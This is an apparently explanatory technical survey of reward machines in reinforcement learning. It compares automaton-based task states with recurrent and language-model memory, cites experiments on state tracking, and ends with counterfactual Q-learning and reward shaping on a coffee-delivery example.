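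| Reward | Best memoryless policy | Best policy with one bit of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Markov: 1 for entering the office | Goes straight to the office; return 1, no coffee | The same |
| History-dependent: 1 for entering with coffee | Goes right with probability 0.70; return 0.39, coffee in 70% of episodes | Fetches coffee, then delivers it; return 0.81, coffee every time |

How much a policy loses by having no memory depends on how much delay matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best memoryless policy goes right with probability 0.88 and earns 0.75, while the policy with memory earns 0.98.

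The policy can get its one bit from the machine state or from its own memory. As *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) explains, an optimal memoryless strategy on the product process becomes a finite-memory strategy on the original one. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write this as a "history policy":

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, δ\*(u₀, L(τ))).

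Here τ is the sequence of states that led to s, L(τ) is the corresponding sequence of labels, and δ\* runs the machine through those labels from its initial state u₀. The agent reconstructs the machine state from the history and then acts as the product policy would. A recurrent network that has learned this reconstruction, or anything equivalent to it, does not need the machine state as an input.

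Shehab and colleagues also use the relationship in reverse, to infer a machine from behaviour without seeing its rewards, labels or states. If a policy acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, the machine must be in different states after them. In the corridor, the agent goes right from the start cell at first and left after visiting the coffee, so the machine needs at least two states. They prove that histories of up to |S|u² states are long enough for this comparison, where u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. With three cells and two machine states, that is 12. A policy with memory can therefore reveal much of the machine's structure, but only the distinctions that affect the policy's behaviour.

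A recurrent policy can thus replace the machine state as an input, but it can't replace a reward that depends on history. The top row of the table is the same for both agents because memory only lets an agent act on a distinction already present in its reward. A designer could add the coffee bit to the state and use a Markov reward there, but the evaluator would then read the memory from the state.

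Giving the learner the machine's rules does not change either row. An agent that enters the office without coffee and gets a reward of 0 could use the rules to work out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee. It might then learn the errand sooner, but the best policy and its return would be the same.

### What the agent has to observe

For a recurrent policy to replace the machine state, the agent must be able to recover the relevant events from its observations. In the corridor it can, because arriving at the coffee cell always means getting coffee. It couldn't if the coffee machine worked on only half of the visits, at random, and the labelling function's output showed whether the cup was full but the agent's observations didn't.

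An agent that sees the machine state goes back for coffee until it has some. Its expected return X satisfies X = 0.81(½ + ½X), which gives about 0.68. An agent with a perfect memory of its own moves knows only how many times it has visited the coffee cell. If it visits once and then goes to the office, its expected return is 0.81 × ½, or 0.41. Two visits give 0.81² × ¾, or 0.49, and three give 0.81³ × ⅞, or 0.47. Its best expected return is 0.49, and a larger network would not help, because the agent cannot observe whether it has coffee. The machine state provides that observation as well as memory. Comparing a recurrent agent with one that sees the machine state is therefore a fair test of memory only if both can detect the same events.

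The definition of the labelling function can guarantee this. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) defines labels on observations and actions instead of the environment's hidden state. The machine state is then a function of what the agent has seen and done, so a policy with enough memory can in principle compute it. Rewards can also carry information if the policy receives past rewards as an input. For example, if the evaluator gave a small reward for a full cup, the agent could learn from that reward that it had coffee.

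Even an observed event is useless once the agent drops it from memory. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) study agents that keep a small, fixed number of past observations and learn which one to drop when a new one arrives. Their guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the agent's expected return is the same after any two histories that leave the same observations in memory. They argue that this assumption holds in many standard memory benchmarks, but give the coffee errand as a counterexample.

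In their version, the agent sees only its (x, y) position in the office grid. Two walks can end on the same square with the same positions in memory, even though only one crossed a decoration. Reaching the office with coffee then gives a reward of 0 after that walk and 1 after the other. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the reward machine as unobservable and point out that the agent is acting in the product of positions and machine states. The agent can still tell from its position when each relevant event happens, but a limited memory may not keep that position. The agent with the unreliable coffee machine, by contrast, never receives the information at all.

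The counterexample also concerns predicting returns, which can require more memory than choosing actions. Suppose that breaking a decoration forfeits the reward but does not end the episode. Predicting the return then requires remembering the breakage, but choosing actions does not, because every action is worth 0 from then on. The policy needs to remember only the coffee, for which one stored observation is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues accept that the failure can be benign in this way if a few key observations determine the machine state, the agent learns to keep them, and the remaining errors make its estimates too pessimistic without changing its actions.

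### Tasks that need only one kind of memory

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. The reward for such a task must depend on history, but whether the policy must too depends on the task. In the XOR task, the evaluator needs a record of the agent's first action to check that the second one is different, but a policy that always takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁ earns the highest possible return without memory. The theorem therefore does not support the inference in *Beyond Sliding Windows* that agents must rely on histories of observations.

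In the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, by contrast, the policy needs memory but the reward does not. A hallway connects three rooms, and a button in one of them makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. It sees only the room it is in. A reward machine with a single state gives the right rewards, since the reward for eating a cookie is always 1. But the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and whether it has since found one room empty, which means the cookie must be in the other.

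This does not contradict the theorem about memoryless policies, because the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. When the agent observes only part of it, memory can help even if the reward is Markov. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) similarly distinguishes processes in which the Markov property fails for the rewards, the transitions, or both.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give two larger machines for the cookie domain that produce the same rewards. One has three states, for when the agent should press the button, check the first room, or go to the second. The other has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in one room, and a cookie in the other. With the four-state machine, the agent's observation and the machine state together are Markov. An algorithm that searched for the smallest machine with the right rewards would choose the one-state version,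 which is useless as a memory. Their method therefore looks for a machine that helps predict the next observation. Such a machine may be a good way to handle partial observation, but the limits of Markov reward don't justify it, because a Markov reward already expresses the task.

The machine's rules are also harder to use here. In the fully observed corridor, the learner can safely compute what a real step would have earned from another machine state. In the cookie domain, an agent may find a cookie, which can't happen in the "no cookie" state. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that using this experience to update the policy for that state biases the estimates.

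*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* formalizes the distinction by defining a reward as "structurally sparse" if no machine over the agent's observations reproduces the expected return, or if some machine does so without making the observation and machine state together Markov. One example is a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A wrong step sends the agent back to the beginning but leaves the path unchanged, so the agent should remember which steps were safe. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a machine with one state can compute it. In another task, the agent sees ten symbols and must then repeat them in reverse. Every machine that reproduces the return in this task has to store the sequence, so the evaluator and the policy need the same memory. How often rewards arrive does not determine whether they are structurally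 sparse, because a reward on every step may still depend on nothing that the policy has to remember.

### Language models, where the state is the history

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state usually includes the history. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes the standard setup for models that reason before they answer, in which the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far and the action is the next token. Any score that depends only on this text is therefore a Markov reward. If a language model controlled the coffee agent and its context listed every move, "has visited the coffee" would be a property of the current state. The impossibility results would then give no reason to add an automaton.

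The policy's memory may still include text that the evaluator ignores. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) separates the tokens that form the response from "thought" tokens, which do not affect how the response is evaluated. In one approach, a parser extracts the answer for scoring, while the model also conditions on its reasoning.

The reverse can happen if the policy loses access to earlier text. *The Markovian Thinker* proposes conditioning the model on a state of constant size, because the computation for attention over the full text grows quadratically with its length. If the evaluator scores only the final answer, the model can lose earlier reasoning as long as it keeps what the answer requires. But if the reward also penalised using the same tool twice, it would depend on history again once the first use had dropped out of the model's state.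 The designer would then have to make sure the retained text recorded that use.

Keeping the full history makes the reward Markov, but it may make the policy hard to learn. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) demonstrates this with small neural networks and a combination lock. The lock has ten states in a row and two actions, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. A network given the current state learned the correct sequence within 30,000 steps, while one given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The reward was Markov over the lock's states, so the difference came from the policy's input.

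They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three kinds of logic puzzle. One version received the initial puzzle and all the actions it had taken so far. The other received the current state of the puzzle, and a separately trained model estimated how each action changed that state. Both versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Puzzle | Accuracy with the action history | Accuracy with the current state |
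|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

Most conversations lack the exact, compact states that these puzzles have, so the results are weak evidence that explicit states would help as much with ordinary text. The added input was also the state of the environment, not of a reward machine. But the experiment does show that a model can have the relevant information and still fail to use it. The initial puzzle and the moves completely determine the current position, yet the model that had to work out the position for itself solved almost none of the Sokoban and Futoshiki puzzles.

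## Do recurrent policies learn the task state from reward alone?

A recurrent policy can fail to track the task state either because the network lacks the capacity to represent it or because training on reward never leads the network to represent it, even though it could. Yuan and Xie's puzzle results already suggested that an agent can receive information without making use of it. If reward alone reliably taught agents the task state, showing them the machine state would add little, at least when the reward depends on history. That qualification is needed because policy memory can't make up for a reward that doesn't depend on history.

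### Steering an automaton that the agent cannot see

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures capacity and learning separately. The agent steers a hidden finite automaton. Training episodes are sequences of 4 to 32 symbols, each of which moves the automaton from one state to another. The agent chooses each symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how much time is left. It gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, so the automaton is in effect a reward machine that gives reward only at the end. The symbols fully determine the automaton's state, so missing observations can't explain an agent's failure to track it.

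In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. Guessing wins half the time. An agent that knows the current parity wins whenever it controls the last symbol, and half the time otherwise, for a success rate of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. For any automaton, the best achievable success rate follows from working backwards from the end:

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

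Here q is the automaton's state, r the number of steps left, δ the transition function and c the probability that the agent controls a step. V(q, 0) is 1 in accepting states and 0 in others. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this optimum, so optimal play scores 1 and random play on parity scores 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

To test whether the network has stored the automaton's state, Allchin trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the true state from the network's internal activity. The "probe gap" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. To test capacity separately, Allchin trains the same kind of network directly on the correct states. A GRU with 128 hidden units passed this test perfectly, even on sequences four times longer than those in training, so when a GRU trained on reward fails the probe, the cause is its training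 rather than a lack of capacity. A plain transformer reached only 0.54 on longer parity sequences, about chance.

### Weak training, stronger training and shaped rewards

Allchin trained GRU policies with two standard algorithms, the fairly weak A2C and the stronger PPO. Each algorithm either credited every action with the full final reward or discounted the credit for earlier actions. The second task in the table is to produce a binary number divisible by 3, which requires three automaton states, one for each remainder.

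| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: score | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| A2C, full credit, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

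With A2C and full credit, the agents did no better than random play, and the probe found almost nothing about the task state. PPO improved both measures, though results varied a lot between runs. Before running PPO, Allchin had written down two possible explanations for the failure, a weak algorithm and an uninformative final reward, and the results favored the first. But a weak algorithm doesn't fully explain the failure, because with longer training A2C nearly solved divisibility by 3 but did not improve on parity, which needs one fewer state.

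For comparison, Allchin gave some agents the extra training objective of predicting the automaton's true state. These agents had probe gaps of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on divisibility by 3, so the best reward-only agents had learned almost as much about the state as these agents did in the easier task.

Recurrent policies trained from reward alone fell further behind as the counters got bigger. PPO's score dropped from 0.94 for divisibility by 3 to 0.46 for divisibility by 11, and its probe gap dropped from 99% of the comparison agents' gap to 31%, although the decline was uneven. The same GRU tracked every counter perfectly when it was trained on the correct states.

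Shaping the reward greatly increased the probe gap, to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by 3. These gaps were about as high as with the extra objective, although the agent still never saw the state. Allchin added γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward for each step from state q to q′, where Φ is the value from the backward calculation. Shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The improvement is indirect evidence in favor of reward machines. Computing the shaping term requires knowing the automaton and its current state, and here that knowledge helped through the reward, without being an input to the policy.

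Occasional information about the state also helped. In a five-state counter, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol on each step that identified the automaton's state one time in ten and was random otherwise. This raised the score from 0.50 to 0.90. When the network was also trained to predict these symbols, the score rose only slightly further, to 0.93, but on sequences longer than those in training it rose from 0.61 to 0.80. An agent that sees the machine state on every step gets far more information than this.

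### Automata that never forget

The automaton for parity is a *permutation automaton*, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, and this property turned out to predict failure. A 1 swaps even and odd, and a 0 leaves both alone, so two histories that differ in parity still differ after the same symbols are added to both. The automaton for "the last symbol was 0" also has two states, but each symbol sends both to the same state, so the agent can forget everything before the latest symbol.

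Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five GRU policies with PPO on each. State learning counted as a failure on an automaton if the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state.

| Type of automaton | Number | State not learned | State learned, score below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
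| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The result changed little with a different probe, threshold or network. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures, and the share of permutation automata that failed stayed between 75% and 87% as the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.7. LSTM networks gave similar results on the first 33 automata.

Permutation automata may be hard to learn because later random symbols can hide an early choice's effect on the reward. Suppose the agent picks a symbol early in a parity episode and the environment later draws just one at random. Even and odd are then equally likely whatever the agent picked, unless it reacts to the random symbol, which it hasn't learned to do early in training. The final reward therefore carries no information about the early choice. For a policy that doesn't react to later symbols, Allchin proves that the expected learning signal for a choice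 made s steps before the end is at most a constant times (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ, where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity, σ is 0, so with c = ½ the bound shrinks to about 0.1% of its starting value over ten steps. Allchin offers this as a candidate explanation, since a policy that does react can escape the bound.

The pattern also has exceptions. A permutation automaton that let the agent leave the state unchanged was learnable, and adding an action that does this to the five-state counter raised its score from 0.50 to 0.89. None of the properties Allchin tried explained the 20 failures among the other automata.

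Most ordinary reward machine tasks do not produce permutation automata. In the coffee errand, the label {coffee} takes both u₀ and u₁ to u₁, so the machine merges states. A designer who writes tasks in LTLf will never produce a permutation automaton, apart from trivial ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) restates the classical result that LTL can define exactly the *aperiodic* languages. In an aperiodic automaton, if a sequence of symbols repeats often enough, one more repetition changes nothing. In a permutation automaton, a symbol that moves a state keeps moving it however often the symbol repeats, just as each further 1 flips the parity. The simplest case is having even length, which is De Giacomo and Vardi's example of a property that LTLf cannot express.

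The figure of 86 out of 103 doesn't measure how often agents fail on the tasks people usually specify, because Allchin deliberately oversampled permutation automata. The ones predicted to be hardest make up only about 1% of random automata that pass the study's filter. Agents learned all seven automata that Allchin extracted from business and hospital logs, which covered processes such as loan applications, fines and sepsis treatment. All seven merge states. The automaton for the check digit in product barcodes, however, is a permutation automaton with 20 states, and the probe stayed at chance.

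### When the score and the probe disagree

A designer might worry more about an agent that earns a high reward without learning the task state, because it could fail later in unfamiliar conditions, but this was rare. Of the 106 automata whose state the agents had not learned, only two had scores of at least 0.85, and the median score was 0.48. In this setting, then, a designer can usually detect the problem from the low reward.

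However, an agent can score poorly even when its network has stored the task state. When the task was to end the sequence with 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the score was only 0.41. Giving such an agent the machine state would supply information its network already contains, though perhaps in a more usable form. On the related task of ending with 101, Allchin edited the network's activity to change the stored state and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. In two of five runs, this worked no better than a random edit of the same size, and in the best run it worked 47% of the time. The policy may therefore not be using the state even when a probe can read it from the network.

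### What the reward pays for, and which network receives it

Allchin's main comparisons hold the network fixed. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* instead compares five kinds of memory and a memoryless control. Two of the five, GRUs and LSTMs, are the classic recurrent networks. The other three, RetNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, are newer designs that update their memory by mostly linear rules, which makes them faster to train on long sequences. The main environment is MysteryPath, the grid described earlier in which the agent must remember the safe steps of an invisible path.

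The experiment also varied the reward. One version rewarded only reaching the goal, and another added 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for observations that were new in that episode, calculated with either E3B or NovelD. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs. Its last column shows results for repeating ten symbols in reverse, a task where there is nothing to explore.

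| Memory | MysteryPath, goal only | With E3B bonus | With reward for progress | Reverse recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With the goal reward alone, every network did badly on MysteryPath, and the differences between them were small. Rewarding progress raised RetNet from 0.16 to 0.75 but the GRU only from 0.14 to 0.31. On reverse recall, however, the GRU succeeded 90% of the time and RetNet never did, so RetNet's lead on MysteryPath doesn't show that it has the better memory overall. All networks also shared one set of training parameters, which may have suited some better than others.

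Rewarding the behavior that requires memory helped, but more frequent rewards were not enough by themselves. Another version gave small rewards for revisiting squares. These rewards carried no information about the path, and the success rates of all five networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07.

A third version added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy never steps off the path, so the optimum was the same as before, but every network's success rate dropped to zero. The agents learned to stay on familiar safe squares until time ran out. In the runs the paper reports in detail, agents without an exploration bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Both bonuses restored learning, even though the NovelD bonus was smaller than the penalty.

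An apparent failure of memory can thus be a failure to explore, as a second environment shows even more clearly. The agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and pick the matching object at the end. With a narrow field of view, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents did no better than guessing, with success rates of about 0.50. With the E3B bonus, they reached 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91. They were able to store the one necessary bit, but without the bonus they had not learned to go and look at the object.

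The reward for progress has the same ambiguity. It reinforces steps that depend on remembering the path, but it also encourages the agent to try squares further along. The study measured success rates and did not examine the networks' internals, so its results don't show how much of RetNet's improvement came from better memory. Either way, someone who knew the path had to design that reward, much as someone has to write the intermediate rewards in a reward machine.

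### Learned reward machines against LSTM agents

Toro Icarte and colleagues' work on learning reward machines (2019, with a longer version in 2021) offers the most direct comparison between the two kinds of memory. Their agent receives only the labelling function. It collects 200,000 steps of random experience, searches for a machine with at most ten states that predicts which labels can come next, and trains a policy that takes the current observation and the machine state as input. If the agent encounters a label that the machine's predictions excluded, it searches again, and if it finds a better machine, it starts training a new policy.

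The tests used three environments with the same layout of rooms and a hallway. One is the cookie domain. In another, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in one room indicate which symbol the agent should visit elsewhere. In the third, the agent has to find two keys, carry them one at a time and open two doors. The hallway makes these tasks hard because the agent sees long stretches of identical observations there, while the right action depends on what it saw before.

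The baselines were three algorithms with LSTM memory (A3C, ACER and PPO) and one that saw the last ten observations. All of them received the output of the labelling function, so they could detect the same events as the agents with learned reward machines. The reporting favored the LSTM methods, because the graphs show the best of at least 30 runs for each of them but the median of 30 runs for the learned machines. The LSTM agents beat random play but made little progress in any environment. The agents with learned machines reached the optimum in the cookie domain and came close to it in the symbol domain. In the two-key domain, agents that also used the machine to reinterpret their experience did considerably better than agents that used it only as memory.

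This is strong evidence that an LSTM trained on reward can miss a small and useful automaton. It is weaker evidence that the memory has to be an automaton, because the machine learned to predict future labels while the LSTM learned from reward. Allchin's experiments suggest that this difference alone could matter, since a GRU that also predicted informative observations learned the state better. An LSTM trained to predict the next label would have been a fairer comparison.

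The comparison by Toro Icarte and colleagues also relied on older algorithms, from 2016 and 2017, to train its recurrent agents. Allchin cites *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Tianwei Ni and colleagues, 2022) for the view that such agents are strong competitors on partially observed tasks. In MysteryPath, the choice of recurrent network can also change the outcome several-fold, though in either direction. The gap that Toro Icarte and colleagues found may therefore be smaller with current methods. But the GRU in Allchin's experiments was trained with PPO and still missed the state of many small automata, so better algorithms have not removed the problem.

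### Updating the instruction, or leaving the agent to remember

A policy can also get its memory from an instruction that changes as the agent carries it out. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) give the agent a new LTL formula in each episode and rewrite it after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. The formula F(red ∧ F green), "go to red and then to green", becomes F green as soon as the agent reaches red. The rewritten formula serves as the machine state. They prove that, as in the product process, a policy that receives this formula as input needs no other memory to be optimal.

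They also tested the alternative, in which the agent always sees the original formula and a GRU has to keep track of progress. The tasks took place on a 7 by 7 grid with 12 different letters. In "ordered" tasks, the agent had to visit letters in several sequences at once, and in "avoidance" tasks it also had to stay away from certain letters. The reward was 1 for success and −1 for breaking a rule. The table compares the GRU policy with a memoryless policy that received the rewritten formula.

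| Tasks | Rewritten formula | Original formula and GRU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, as in training | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Ordered, longer sequences | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Ordered, more sequences at once | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Avoidance, as in training | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Avoidance, longer sequences | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Avoidance, more sequences at once | 0.58 | −0.35 |

Every agent saw the whole grid with its letters, so the GRU policy could in principle work out what it had already done. It usually succeeded on ordered tasks from the training distribution, but even there it took longer and earned about half the discounted return (0.24 against 0.46).

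Some of this gap arises because the GRU had to learn what LTL formulas mean and how each event changes them, which is harder than remembering past events. There were more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible ordered tasks, so it had to do this for formulas it had never seen. The rewriting procedure supplied that knowledge. An agent with one fixed task has to learn only one automaton, so the experiment is good evidence for explicit task states when instructions keep changing, but weaker evidence when the task is fixed.

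The method also can't use some kinds of instruction, because its reward arrives when the formula becomes definitely true or false, which never happens to a formula such as "visit the room infinitely often". *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that general LTL tasks need information the rewritten formula doesn't contain, and builds on the approach using automata.

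### Which automata an architecture can track

GRUs have enough capacity for the automata in these experiments, but other architectures are more limited. Petty and colleagues sort state tracking into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a program sets each variable only once. The coffee errand belongs to this level because its machine never returns to a state it has left. The second level allows new values to overwrite old ones, as when a door opens and closes. It covers everything that LTL can define. The third adds updates that depend on the old value, such as parity or any other count that starts again after reaching its maximum. The hardest level has no restrictions and includes swaps between variables.

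Experiments with 275-million-parameter models compared transformers, which look back over the whole input, with models built from Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a summary forward. The models were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Level | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | Has the agent picked up coffee? | Learns it, but fails on much longer sequences | Works at all lengths |
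| Overwrite | Is the door open? | Learns it, but fails on much longer sequences | Works at all lengths |
| Update from the old value | Is the count even? | Fails on longer sequences | Works at all lengths |
| Unrestricted | Who is in which room after many swaps? | Does not fully learn even the training lengths | Learns the training lengths, then degrades |

Theory partly explains the results. Petty and colleagues prove that, for every task at the first two levels, some Gated DeltaNet can track the state exactly at any length. Common idealized models of a transformer can express only some of the tasks at the second level, so there are LTL tasks that such a transformer is not expected to handle at lengths far beyond its training.

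Recurrence alone does not remove such limits. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) explains that common state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, although recurrent, share the limits of transformers with a fixed number of layers. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they can't solve the hardest tracking problems for inputs of every length. One way around this is to allow negative eigenvalues in the model's update rule, which roughly means that a step can flip the sign of a stored value as well as shrink it. Another is to make the update nonlinear, as the paper does and as GRUs and LSTMs always have.

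Tracking swaps is sometimes possible, because some swap tasks break down into simpler parts. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) uses two small automata to track the six arrangements of three items. One tracks parity, and the other is a three-state counter whose direction depends on that parity. Swaps of five items cannot be broken down into counters this way, so researchers use them for the hardest tests.

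These limits give little support to reward machines for typical tasks. An LTLf formula always translates to an automaton in the first two levels, which both GRUs and Gated DeltaNets can represent. The limits matter more for a transformer agent that must track a very long episode without writing anything down.

### From small networks to large models

Allchin's GRU had about 63,000 parameters and started from random weights. To test whether the findings hold for larger, pretrained models, Allchin repeated parts of the study with Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models received each step as a description in words and could not write out any reasoning.

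Before any training on a five-state counter, a probe could already read the counter's state from the 3-billion-parameter model with 0.61 accuracy after 8 symbols, where chance is 0.20. After 24 symbols, its accuracy was close to chance. Fine-tuning the models to predict the true state achieved about half of the possible improvement at 8 symbols on counters with three or more states, but only 13% to 25% at 24 symbols, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Each combination had only one run, so these figures show what that training achieved, which may be less than the models can do.

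Training on reward was unstable. On a seven-state counter with 8 symbols, Allchin calculated that an agent that remembered only the last symbol could score at most 0.71. Six runs with the 3-billion-parameter model spent time on a plateau below that level. Five then climbed to about 0.95 or higher, which requires more memory, but four of those later collapsed to below random play and the other returned to the plateau. In two of the collapsed runs, a probe could still read the state, so the models had lost the ability to act on it. These trials are too small to show how reward training works at the scale of current leading models, but they give reason not to assume that a larger network trained on reward will reliably develop memory.

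Current models can also write down the state after each event, so that it is in their context and they don't have to keep it in their hidden activity. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, found that a 27-billion-parameter model correctly tracked two successive rearrangements of five items in 3 of 100 cases without written reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it.

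Long sequences are still difficult. Petty and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Lee shows that limits on output length explain part of this. On one set of 30 problems from the third level, Opus 5.5 solved all 17 that it finished and reached the output limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol, however, finished 28 and got only one right. With four times the output limit and more reasoning effort, it still solved only 4 of 30.

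In Lee's own test, five people swap rooms 1,000 times and the model must work out where everyone ends up. Three of ten models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all five documents by reasoning alone. Lee then asked models only to list the swaps, and a small program tracked the rooms. The program is in effect an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. With the program, all seven models tested both ways at this length solved every document. Sonnet 5.5 had already solved them all, but its median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds and its cost fell by 55%.

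The language model plays the role of a reward machine's labelling function, and the program plays the role of its automaton. This setup has the same weakness as a reward machine, since one misread swap makes every later state wrong. Two smaller models together misread only 3 of about 10,000 events, yet each solved only three of its five longest documents. Lee works for a company and was testing that company's own method, with five documents at each length. A simple text-matching rule with the same program also solved all the room documents, so the benefit came more from exact tracking than from anything specific to the method.

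The external automaton doesn't have to come from a designer. In Lee's experiments, GPT-6 Sol and Luna solved 24 to 27 of the 30 problems in each set from Petty and colleagues' benchmark when they could write and run their own code, against at most 2 by reasoning alone under the standard output limit. This suggests that an agent able to write programs can build an explicit task state for itself when it can read the events and knows the rules. The experiments involved no reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether reward would teach a model to do this. Allchin's agents had to discover the rules from reward, and small networks most often failed at that step.

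## Sample efficiency when expressivity is held equal

Experiments can separate sample efficiency from expressive power by comparing two learners on the product process. Both observe the environment state s and the machine state u and receive the same rewards, so they have the same optimal policies. One learner, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the cross-product baseline, treats each pair (s, u) as a single opaque state and runs a standard algorithm. The other also uses the machine's transition and reward functions during training. If the second learner needs fewer steps, expressive power can't be the reason.

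### Counterfactual experience

On the product process, Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action a. After a step to (s′, u′) with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), or towards r if the episode has ended.

Suppose the coffee agent is on square 1 without coffee and steps left into the office. The baseline makes one update, from which it learns that entering the office empty-handed earns nothing. But the machine's rules also determine what the same step would have earned with coffee. Learning from counterfactual experience means making an update for every machine state, whichever one the agent was really in:

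| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target for going left from square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × the best estimate on square 0 in u₀ |
| u₁, has coffee (imagined) | delivered (end) | 1 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the imagined row raises q(1, u₁, left) to 0.5. When the agent next walks from square 2 to the office, still without coffee, q(2, u₁, left) rises to 0.225. Left now has the highest estimate for carrying coffee from square 2, although the agent has never had any. The baseline learns much more slowly. Even if it always takes the direct route, its first delivery raises only the estimate for the last step, and each further delivery makes the estimate positive one step earlier on the route. The start square gets a positive estimate on the eighth delivery.

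Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The usual proof still applies because the environment's next state depends on s and a but not on u, so an imagined record has the same probability as a real one. Some imagined records are useless but harmless, such as one of leaving square 5 without coffee, which can't happen in the errand.

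The proof assumes that the machine state does not affect how the environment behaves. If a robot slipped more often while carrying a full cup, its steps without coffee would be poor evidence about steps with coffee. The designer would have to include the cup in the environment state, and the imagined records would no longer cover both cases.

The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy might not have chosen. Q-learning, DQN (its neural version) and DDPG (for continuous actions) are all off-policy. The method can't use PPO, which several of the recurrent agents in the previous section used, because PPO is on-policy.

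The 2018 version of the idea, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate value function for each machine state. It makes the same updates as the newer version when the values are stored in a table. With neural networks, the older version trains one small network per machine state, while the newer one trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. The two performed about equally well in one test, but the single network had to be much wider.

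### Shaping the reward from the machine

A learner can also use the machine to add intermediate rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label as its action. For the coffee errand with γ = 0.9, this gives u₁ a value of 1, because delivery is one label away, and u₀ a value of 0.9. The potential Φ is the negative of this value, and 0 in terminal states. Each step then earns a bonus of γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

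| Step | Original reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Agent picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
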